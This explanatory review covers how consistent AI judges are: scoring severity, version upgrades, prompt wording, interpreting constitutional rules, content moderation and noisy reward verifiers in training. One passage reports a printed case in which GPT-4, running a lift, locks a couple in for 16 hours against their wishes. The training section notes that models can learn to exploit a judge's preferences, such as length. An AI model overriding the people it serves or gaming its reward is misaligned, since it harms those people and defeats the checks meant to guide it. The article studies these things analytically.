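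The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them or how strict those people were, so Claude wasn't necessarily too harsh. But the gap between the two models would be the same with any human standard.

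A gap of this size matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on their scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher judges.

On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while the two trained people's average marks differed by about 1%. This exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of eleven judges will normally be further apart than two judges would be. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found the judges' severity 8 to 15 times as variable as the people's. A standard deviation estimated from two people is very rough, but the difference is too large for that to account for it.

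An earlier, much smaller study found the reverse. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two experienced human raters and seven AI models mark 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 American students. The models differed less in average severity than the two people did, but more in how they ranked the students. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the reliability coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the people. Sunkavalli's judges received only a rubric, but Song and colleagues also gave the models marked sample answers, which may have put them on a common scale. If so, examples can bring judges' average marks closer without making them agree about which student wrote better.

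### Why correlation leaves out severity

Researchers often choose an AI judge by how well its marks correlate with human ones. The formula for the correlation between a judge's marks x and human marks y is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, which the formula first subtracts from the marks. Suppose three essays have human marks of 400, 600 and 800. A judge that gives 400, 600 and 800 has a correlation of 1, and so does a judge that gives 200, 400 and 600. Taking 200 points off every essay also lowers the judge's average by 200, so the differences used in the formula stay the same.

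All twelve of Sunkavalli's judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores on the Brazilian essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, but Claude's marks averaged 149 points lower. Someone comparing only correlations would have no reason to prefer either, although many students would pass with one and fail with the other.

Generalizability theory has separate coefficients for ranking and for absolute marks:

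for ranking: essay variance / (essay + judge × essay + repetition)

for absolute marks: essay variance / (essay + judge + judge × essay + repetition)

Sunkavalli's variances give about 0.72 for the first and 0.60 for the second when one judge marks each essay once. Only the second takes severity into account, so it is the relevant figure when there is a pass mark or when different judges mark different students.

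A model's severity can also change from one set of essays to another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, but it scored the English ones below the human raters by an average of 19% of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge on the Brazilian essays but the sixth harshest of eleven on the English ones. A buyer who knows a judge's severity on one exam could therefore be badly wrong about its severity on another.

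A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Part of this is a statistical artefact. Some essays reached the top fifth because a human marker happened to be generous, so any second marker would tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by sorting them with one trained rater's marks and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges were still harsher on better essays in two of the four sets, but there was no such pattern in the third and the pattern was reversed in the fourth.

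### When the provider releases a new version

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models. In all five, the average mark on the Brazilian essays shifted by more than chance would explain. Weighted kappa, in the last column, is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
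|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

If a school switched its grader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, marks would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Upgrades don't shift marks in a consistent direction, so nobody could have predicted this fall from the previous upgrade, which raised marks by 45 points.

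The data supported neither of the study's two preregistered hypotheses about the consequences of severity. One was that a new version of a judge would change in severity while its agreement with human scores stayed the same, so anyone monitoring agreement would miss the change. But agreement, measured by weighted kappa, also clearly changed in four of the five pairs. That result depends on the measure, because weighted kappa falls when a judge's marks are uniformly too low. Correlation never changed by more than 0.03, so someone monitoring it could easily have missed all five changes in severity.

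The other hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change the judges' ranking by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance could produce one of 0.107. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for choosing a judge, because the best and worst judges were only about 0.20 apart and the test could detect only reversals of at least about half that gap.

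A preregistered claim about accuracy also failed. Even with three calls averaged, the best judge matched the human marks more closely than a second trained person did in only one of the four English sets. Averaging repeated calls reduces occasion noise but does not correct a judge's severity.

### Does a new judge rank cases differently?

Sunkavalli used commercially hosted models, so changes in the provider's software may have contributed to the shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by using downloadable models with fixed weights. They had three judges and each judge's successor score the same machine-learning research proposals at a temperature of 0.6, then counted how many of the top 30% of proposals lost their place under the new version. Some would lose it even if the same version scored everything again, so the last column gives the turnover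 beyond that noise.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (standard deviations) | Top 30% replaced | Beyond ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Mistral's 59% turnover is the most striking figure, but the last column implies that about 45% of the selection would have changed without a new version. Gemma is a better example of a real change in ranking. Its average score barely moved because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter with the weakest third of the proposals but 0.43 more lenient with the strongest third. The new version was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so the change in ranking was probably an improvement.

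The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. The model failed to turn this assessment into a score. Rewording the instructions partly fixed the problem, which didn't occur when the same model reviewed computer code.

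Replacing a judge model can also change accuracy and biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, on four human-labelled datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed an improvement that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both came from moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a dataset of answer pairs designed to mislead judges.

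Larger models were not always more accurate. On PandaLM, a broader collection of answer pairs, the smallest Qwen model had an accuracy of 78% and the largest had 77%. No judge came first on all four collections.

Biases shrank more clearly than errors did. On LLMBar, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places fell from 32.0% for the smallest Qwen model to between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. Yang and colleagues also padded answers with a fixed, harmless passage to measure the bias towards longer answers, which fell from 0.547 to about 0.13.

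Two equally accurate versions may still disagree on many cases. The statistical test that Yang and colleagues used compares how many verdicts went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. If 50 went each way, the test would show no difference, although 100 verdicts had changed.

### Separating wording from chance

The wording of the instructions is another source of variation. About 95% of pairs of judges kept their order of severity when Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, but only about 78% did when he paraphrased the English one. An investigator can cross wordings with cases, just as they cross judges with cases.

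Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, did this for judges that choose between two answers. (They are a different group from the one that created Sage.) They gave each judge many rewordings of the same instructions, showed the answers in both orders and repeated every combination. Their measure of total variation is the chance that two verdicts on the same pair of answers differ when the wording and order are drawn at random each time. It splits into four parts:

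total = wording + order + (wording × order) + calls

The call part is the chance that two calls with the same wording and order disagree. The wording × order part arises when some wordings make a judge favour the first answer more than other wordings do.

The opening example has two judges that each choose answer A half the time. The first has an even chance of choosing A or B under every wording of the instructions, while the second always chooses A under half of the wordings and always chooses B under the other half. For both judges, two verdicts with randomly drawn wordings differ half the time, so the total variation is 0.5. All of this variation comes from differences between repeated calls with the same wording for the first judge, and from changes in wording for the second. Repeating the same instructions would therefore never reveal the second judge's sensitivity to wording.

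A few calls per wording are not enough to distinguish the two judges by simple counting. Suppose that an investigator calls the first judge twice under each wording. It will choose A both times under about a quarter of the wordings and B both times under another quarter. Half of the wordings will then seem to fix the verdict, although none of them has any effect. With K wordings, two orders and R calls for each combination, simple counting overstates the wording part on average by:

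(K − 1) / (2KR) × call variation

The remedy is to estimate agreement within a wording only from pairs of separate calls, never counting a call as agreeing with itself. Feng, Meng and colleagues tested it by labelling identical instructions as different wordings, so that the true effect was zero. With two calls per combination, simple counting gave a wording effect of 0.0406 for a Qwen judge, and the corrected figure was −0.0053. (An unbiased estimate of zero will sometimes fall slightly below it.)

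The correction can change which judge looks better. In one comparison, simple counting put sensitivity to wording at 0.025 for Qwen 3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. After correction, the figures were 0.005 and 0.018, because most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity was randomness between calls.

### Lower temperature, more dependence on wording

Users often lower a judge's temperature to make it more consistent. Feng, Meng and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3.6 on 40 pairs of answers, using 48 wordings, both answer orders and four calls per combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the variation between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variation due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Simple counting gave a wording effect of 0.0546 at both temperatures, because its overstatement shrank by almost exactly as much as the real effect grew.

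Suppose, for example, that at a temperature of 1, a judge has a 60% chance of choosing A under one wording and a 40% chance under another, regardless of order.

| Temperature | Chance of A, first wording | Chance of A, second wording | Call variation | Wording variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

The judge's underlying leanings are the same in every row, but differences in wording that only shift the odds at a higher temperature decide the verdict at a lower one. When both wordings favour the same answer, lowering the temperature makes the verdicts agree instead. This was evidently more common for Qwen, because the chance that two calls with different wordings agreed rose from 57% to 71%. Qwen became more consistent overall, but wording accounted for a larger share of its remaining inconsistency.

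Dependence on order grew even more, from 0.055 to 0.178. Among groups of four votes, two in each order, the share that split two–two rose from 19% to 39%.

The rise in wording dependence seems reliable for these models. It recurred on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings, and Gemma 4 showed a smaller rise. But nobody checked by hand that all the rewordings kept the same meaning, so part of the measured dependence may be a correct response to different instructions.

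### Which judge is right?

A crossed panel measures how much judges disagree, but it cannot establish which judge is correct. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then judge all the answers, including their own. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each ranked themselves first, which looks like self-preference, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ranked Gemini first. Zhu and colleagues use the average of the five judges as their reference, and they point out that this average includes any bias all five share.

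Kishore used simulated data, in which the true biases are known, and gave three simulated models the same preference for longer answers. The variance calculation counted this shared preference as real differences between the answers, so the bias made the panel look *more* reliable. Only a comparison with human raters revealed the bias.

Agreement among models is a poor guide to which cases people would find easy. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related question by having 17 small and medium-sized models and eight people rate 1,600 news summaries for four qualities. It used a statistical model that allows for each rater's severity, then measured how far the ratings deviated from the model's predictions. Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality, the correlation between the human and AI deviations was only 0.145.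 The models had more trouble than the people judging whether a summary stuck to the facts, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent.

### Whom does the panel stand for?

The results also depend on which judges are on the panel. Half of Sunkavalli's twelve judges were Claude models, so the 16.7% share for severity describes that panel, not AI judges in general. In generalizability theory, investigators who will always use exactly the same judges can treat the panel as *fixed* and not count the judges' particular preferences as error. If the judges are meant to represent others, the panel is *random* and those preferences count as error. In Kishore's simulation, the same scores had a reliability of 0.98 with the panel treated as fixed and 0.93 with it treated as random.

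Anand shows how much the choice of judges can matter with real models, in a crossed study of 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, with a panel of nine judges, a single judge could reach a reliability of at most 0.600, however many questions it marked. That ceiling rose to 0.798 when Anand kept only the six current models, removing a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a second copy of one judge served through a different provider. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to someone choosing among current models. Asking judges to compare answers directly, instead of scoring each one, raised the ceiling to 0.986, so the scoring method can matter more than the panel.

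Even a well-chosen panel may behave differently on other material. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on what AI systems can reliably check, compared the same four models on three collections of text. Kappas for pairs of models were between 0.92 and 0.99 where the answer was clear, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. No model was consistently the most cautious, so a user couldn't settle the disagreements by adopting the strictest one.

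## AI moderators and other judges applying written rules

The four models in *Not Self-Decidable* may have disagreed about regulatory text because written rules often leave questions open that a judge must settle before reaching a verdict. Suppose a platform bans "harmful" posts and a user publishes a true but humiliating story about a neighbour. A moderator that counts only physical harm will leave the post up, while one that also counts distress and damage to reputation will remove it.

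Each moderator may return the same verdict on every call and after every paraphrase. But if the platform uses both, or replaces one with the other, two people who post equally humiliating stories will be treated differently. The vaguer the rule, the more room stable judges have to differ.

### Fifty-six rules and five judges

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues measured how much judges disagree about 56 real rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language. During training, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better follows a principle, and these choices help shape the final system.

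He et al. turned each principle into a requirement for a single response, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." This probably made the rules harder to apply consistently, because the judge has to decide how fully a response must meet the requirement to pass, rather than just which of two responses is better.

The judges were five downloadable models: two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma, and Llama 3.3 70B. Each read conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between ChatGPT and its users, and answered yes or no to whether ChatGPT's response complied with a rule. The judges always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect their answers.

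The measure of disagreement is *entropy*, which is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges that gave verdict y. If three judges say yes and two say no, the entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97. If only one of the five dissents, it is about 0.72. Entropy rises steeply with the first dissent, so an average of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the judges disagreed.

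For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. This can happen even if each model rarely dissents, since five independent judges that each gave an unusual verdict only 13% of the time would fail to be unanimous on about half the cases. But the judges disagreed much more often on the most disputed rules. They split on 94% of conversations over whether the response would "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and on 86% over whether it showed a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Even one of the least disputed rules, on respecting freedom of thought and religion, divided them on 21%.

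The verdicts on the equality rule were not random, although five judges tossing coins would also split on 94% of cases and would have a similar average entropy (0.83, compared with 0.81 for the rule). One of the Qwen models hardly changed its verdicts even when He and colleagues told it to read the rule in a dozen different ways. The judges evidently had settled but conflicting interpretations of the rule.

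A likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, a judge that requires an explicit statement about equal rights will fail the response, while a judge that only checks for a denial of those rights will pass it. He and colleagues observe that the training method never checks whether a rule applies to the situation.

They also tested how each judge reads rules by default. They told each judge to read a rule narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its words, and then broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict the judge gave without guidance. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but most read a rule about toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. Leaving out guidance therefore doesn't produce a neutral reading.

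Reading a rule broadly can lead a model to take drastic action. In a conversation that He and colleagues print, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. A couple want to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shuts them in, and 16 hours later it still refuses to open the doors, on the grounds that the virus is the greater harm.

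### Telling judges how to read a rule

The first remedy in the study is to give every judge the same instruction for interpreting the rules. He and colleagues adapted 12 instructions from principles that American courts use to read statutes. Under one, the judge follows the rule's purpose. Under another, it assumes that every word adds something, and under a third, it treats a list as complete. They tested the instructions on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations.

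| Rule (shortened) | Entropy without guidance | Average over the 12 instructions | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The best instruction for each rule cut entropy by a quarter to a third, while the average cut ranged from 9% to 24%. Even with the best instruction, entropy for the conversations about equality was 0.55, which means the five judges still split on more than half of them.

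No instruction worked best for every rule. Telling judges not to stretch a rule to situations it doesn't cover reduced entropy from 0.56 to 0.45 for the rule on caution, but raised it from 0.64 to 0.67 for the rule on human control. An instruction can also create disagreement where there was none. For the rule on humanity's benefit, He and colleagues found that under all but one of the instructions, the average rise in entropy on conversations the judges had agreed about was larger than the average fall on those that had divided them. Overall entropy still fell, because the judges had initially disagreed about most of the conversations.

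Agreement is also a questionable way to choose an interpretation, because the instruction that makes the judges agree most may not match what the rule's author meant.

### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes the rule itself. A small language model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording 12 times, each time with a different instruction about how to interpret the rule. He and colleagues searched for a good wording in two ways. In the first, the small model wrote ten versions per round, and the version whose judgments had the lowest entropy went into the next round. In the second, they trained the small model with a reward for agreement among the 12 judgments and for staying close to the original text.

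The table gives the best of the revisions that most of the human reviewers accepted as having much the same meaning as the originals. He and colleagues measured entropy on 5,000 conversations that were not used in the search.

| Original requirement (shortened) | Revised requirement (shortened) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
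| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

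Entropy fell by 72% to 95%, far more than with the first remedy, but the two tests measured different kinds of disagreement. The first compared five models, while the second compared 12 readings by one model, which started with much less disagreement. The same rule can produce very different results on the two measures. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule but was among the most stable within a single model. Two of the five rewritten rules, on torture and on freedom of thought, were also among those the five models disputed least. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rewriting a rule would reduce disagreement between models.

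Three of the revisions also replaced a duty with a prohibition. One rule, for example, changed from requiring a response to oppose torture to forbidding it from promoting torture. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but whether it opposes torture is debatable. The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. Seven people rated whether each revision had substantially changed the meaning, on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved), and the torture rule averaged 0.43.

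The method without training badly distorted the rule about long-term risks, which came to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so He and colleagues want people to review any automatic revision. They also accept that a vague rule can be a reasonable choice, because its author can't foresee every case.

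### Thirty-five versions of one moderator

AI moderators can disagree even without a written rule to interpret. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) studied smaller models trained on labelled examples to detect toxic posts. They trained the same model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions whose error rates were close to that of the best publicly available detector.

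On 34% of the posts in four test collections, at least two of the 35 moderators disagreed. An average pair disagreed on 8.3%. The pairwise figure is the better guide to how much one author's result depends on the seed, because the 34% figure would grow if the researchers added more versions.

Two moderators disagreed half as often as two of the judges to whom Gomez and colleagues compare them, who toss a coin in 34% of their cases. Two such judges would disagree on half of those cases, or 17% of the total. On a typical disputed post, about 86% of the moderators agreed and 14% decided the other way, so a platform could remove much of the inconsistency by taking a majority vote.

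The equally accurate moderators still made many mistakes. The public detector was right about 83% of the time on one collection but only 58% to 68% on the other three, which include many deliberately difficult posts. The moderators disagreed more when human annotators had disagreed, so some of the posts were probably hard to classify. But they sometimes gave opposite verdicts on posts that the annotators had classified unanimously.

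The moderators also disagreed more often about attacks on some groups than on others. At least two moderators disagreed on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts and 30% of posts attacking women or men. In a second family of 16 moderators, trained on other data, disagreement was more than twice as common on racist posts as on posts attacking women or men. The groups targeted by the more disputed posts therefore get less predictable protection.

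### Commercial systems and hate speech

A platform choosing which moderation system to buy faces larger differences than those between random seeds. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used statements about 125 groups of people to compare seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective tool, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They attribute the systems' conflicting verdicts to systematic differences in where each one draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable statements.

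AI moderators differ on sentences that use a slur to say something nice, such as that all members of a group are great people. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful even in these sentences, while other systems seemed to give priority to the overall sentiment. Either approach is a reasonable reading of a ban on "hate speech". If two platforms with the same ban use different systems, one may allow a sentence that the other forbids.

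A University of Pennsylvania summary of *Model-Dependent Moderation* reports that the systems also detected hate speech more effectively when it targeted legally protected classes than when it targeted other groups. A policy that covers only those classes would justify some of this gap, but a policy against attacks on any group would not.

The speaker's identity can also affect the verdict. An early version of *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added the speaker's ethnicity to statements, either by naming it or by implying it through signs such as dialect. Four language models then judged whether each statement was hateful, and some verdicts changed. The published version, by Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), found that the share of changed verdicts differed between ethnicities and that larger models were more robust. Whether every change was a mistake depends on the policy. A slur can mean something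 different when a member of the group it targets uses it, and if the rule doesn't address this, the moderator has to decide how to treat it.

*xList-Hate* (2026) reviews several comparisons of this kind and concludes that language models don't share one stable notion of hate speech. It proposes using a checklist instead of asking models for a single verdict.

### Applying Bluesky's policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested newer models with a real platform's rules. They assembled about 3,000 words of policy for the social network Bluesky (Meta's policy is about 26,000 words) and asked models to assign one of ten warning labels, or none, to each of 4,000 posts. Two of the researchers also labelled every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

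The models mostly agreed. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky itself had labelled, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, measured by Gwet's AC1. Unlike kappa, AC1 stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same. Agreement was higher on the other posts, partly because many of them were harmless.

When the two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked each model to quote the passages that supported its verdict. The rank correlation between how often the two models cited each rule was 0.82 when their verdicts agreed and 0.58 when they differed. For example, Gemma labelled a crude sexual taunt about Christ as intolerance, treating it as an attack on Christians, while Qwen labelled it as rude because of the language. The models gave their reasons after their verdicts, so the rules they cited may not be what led to those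 verdicts.

Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disputed case. They agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.81 for the original labelling. Some drop was inevitable because the disputed posts were the hard ones. Where one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, so it is hard to call either model's verdict an error in those cases.

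When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed definitions and exceptions to the short label descriptions, most pairs of models agreed more often, and the models flagged roughly half as many randomly chosen posts. Adding Bluesky's general principles had little effect on agreement and sometimes reduced it slightly. This is consistent with the effect of sentencing guidelines, which narrowed the differences between judges by giving them specific ranges.

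Precedents were less reliable. Courts treat like cases alike partly by looking up earlier decisions, so Majumdar and colleagues gave the models posts that Bluesky had already labelled, along with some safe ones. When the examples were typical of each label, ten models wrongly flagged an average of 13.6% of random harmless posts. The figure rose to 28.7% when the examples were the ones most similar to the post under review, apparently because a harmless post then came with dozens of violations that resembled it.

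The study also gives evidence about Bluesky's own consistency. For each of the 1,000 labelled posts, the researchers searched 40 million others for the most similar one without a label. They judged 34.6% of these matches to be violations, compared with 83.7% of the labelled posts. Bluesky had therefore left up hundreds of posts without a warning while labelling very similar ones. The search was designed to find missed violations, so the 34.6% figure doesn't measure how common they are among posts in general. Posts that a computer search finds similar can also differ under the policy, and most of the matches were rightly left alone.

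Bluesky's fixed cut-offs may be part of the cause. An image gets the self-harm label if commercial software gives it a score of at least 0.96, so two almost identical images that score 0.95 and 0.96 will be treated differently every time.

### What appeals leave out

Records of appeals are limited evidence of inconsistency, because the share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals. A reversal does mean that two reviewers reached different decisions about the same post. Large platforms publish counts of appeals and reversals, and Meta's Oversight Board publishes rulings on a small selection of the company's decisions.

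Suppose that two platforms each remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and that their appeal reviewers never make a mistake. On the first platform, users appeal 90 of the wrongful removals and 10 of the correct ones, so the reversal rate is 90%. On the second, appealing takes one click, so users appeal 90 of the wrongful removals and 810 of the correct ones, and the reversal rate is 10%. The rates differ even though both platforms wrongly removed the same number of posts. The Oversight Board's reversal rate is even harder to interpret, because the Board chooses difficult and important cases.

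Even if everyone appealed, reversals would measure how often a moderator misapplied the policy, not how inconsistent it was. If a moderator consistently removes breastfeeding photos that the policy allows, reviewers should reverse every removal. Another moderator might decide borderline posts at random and have no decisions reversed, if reviewers uphold any decision the policy permits.

Unequal treatment also usually involves a post that stayed up. If a platform removes one of two equally rude posts, the author of the removed post may never learn about the other, whose author has no reason to complain. The search for matches on Bluesky avoids this problem because it starts from posts that the platform left up.

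Finally, a reversal may come from the reviewer's own leanings. If the platform runs the same model again, the model will usually confirm its first decision, even if an equally good model would have disagreed. Gomez and colleagues point out that identifying an arbitrary decision requires comparing several models.

### Arbitrary decisions and uniform mistakes

Gomez and colleagues argue that removing a post because of the random seed wrongs the person who wrote it. They rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that allows restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary. When the seed determines the removal, they argue, no rule decided the outcome. They hold that the wrong remains even if the decision happens to be legally correct, and that it isn't offset when someone else benefits from the same seed. They acknowledge that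 the treaty mainly binds states, not companies.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. Their main examples are hiring and lending. If a lender's software rejects someone who would have repaid, that one mistake doesn't show that the method is arbitrary, because every selection method makes some mistakes. The applicant would have to show that the lender had good reason to expect a different method to serve its aims better. Even then, lenders have no duty to applicants to pursue profits efficiently. If the software rejects people because of their race, it does wrong them, but because it discriminates racially and not because it is arbitrary.

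Creel and Hellman think this changes when one system makes the decisions everywhere. If one eccentric manager rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another company. If a thousand managers use the same software, its quirks exclude the same people from a large part of the job market. Exclusion on that scale needs a better justification than an arbitrary criterion.

Suppose ten platforms each wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts, and each author publishes one post on all ten. If the platforms share a single consistent moderator, 10% of authors lose their post everywhere and the rest lose nothing. If the platforms use ten moderators with unrelated mistakes, about 65% of authors lose their post on at least one platform, but the chance of losing it on all ten is one in ten billion. The average number of wrongful removals is the same in both cases. The shared moderator is worse if losing a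 post everywhere is much worse than losing it in one place.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Creel and Hellman write about decisions for which nobody has set the criteria, and they allow that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. They tentatively suggest that if an employer advertises certain qualifications and then ignores them, applicants who relied on the advertisement might have a legitimate complaint. A platform that publishes a content policy is in a similar position. It is therefore consistent to hold that an arbitrary removal wrongs an author who relied on the policy, and that there is a further harm if every platform makes the same mistake.

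The practical conflict is over how many moderators to use. Several moderators give an author a second chance only if the author can post elsewhere and the moderators make different mistakes. Creel and Hellman warn that different algorithms based on the same data can still exclude the same people. Using several moderators within a single platform creates the unequal treatment that the policy was supposed to prevent.

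A single AI moderator that misreads a dialect will keep removing posts by people who use it, while a less consistent moderator might let some through. But once somebody notices a consistent mistake, one correction fixes it for everybody.

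## Effects on training, model comparison and monitoring

AI developers use AI judges to train a model, choose among its drafts, rank it against rivals and, once it is in use, flag its bad behaviour. Inconsistent verdicts do more damage in some of these uses than in others, partly because training averages over many thousands of verdicts, while a choice between drafts may depend on a handful.

### Random errors in training

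In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a *verifier* scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs tests on code. When no program can check the answer, developers use an LLM judge or a reward model.

Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, and its errors are otherwise random. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, correct answers earn a − b more than wrong ones on average. A verifier that gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more slowly. If a random half of the verdicts are wrong, the difference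 is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of this situation, predicts that noise mostly slows training as long as a is greater than b, and that training otherwise stagnates or makes the model worse.

A stable error doesn't average out in this way. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, the model can get more reward by writing longer ones, and training will reinforce length just as it reinforces correctness. No style of writing can raise a purely random error on average, so occasion noise is less dangerous in training than stable error. A model can also learn to exploit a single judge's lasting preferences, which would count as pattern noise in a crossed panel, and the errors of a reward model, which gives the same text the same score every time.

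*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, several of which found that random errors do little harm. For example, when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although correct answers should still have earned 0.4 more reward on average than wrong ones.

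Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, with eight attempts at each problem. They reversed all eight results together with probability p. The usual training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a reversal flips the sign of every comparison. On average, this multiplies the training signal by 1 − 2p. The model scored 89.0% without noise. Its score stayed within 1 percentage point of that when p was 20%, fell by about 2 points at 30%, and fell much further from 40%.

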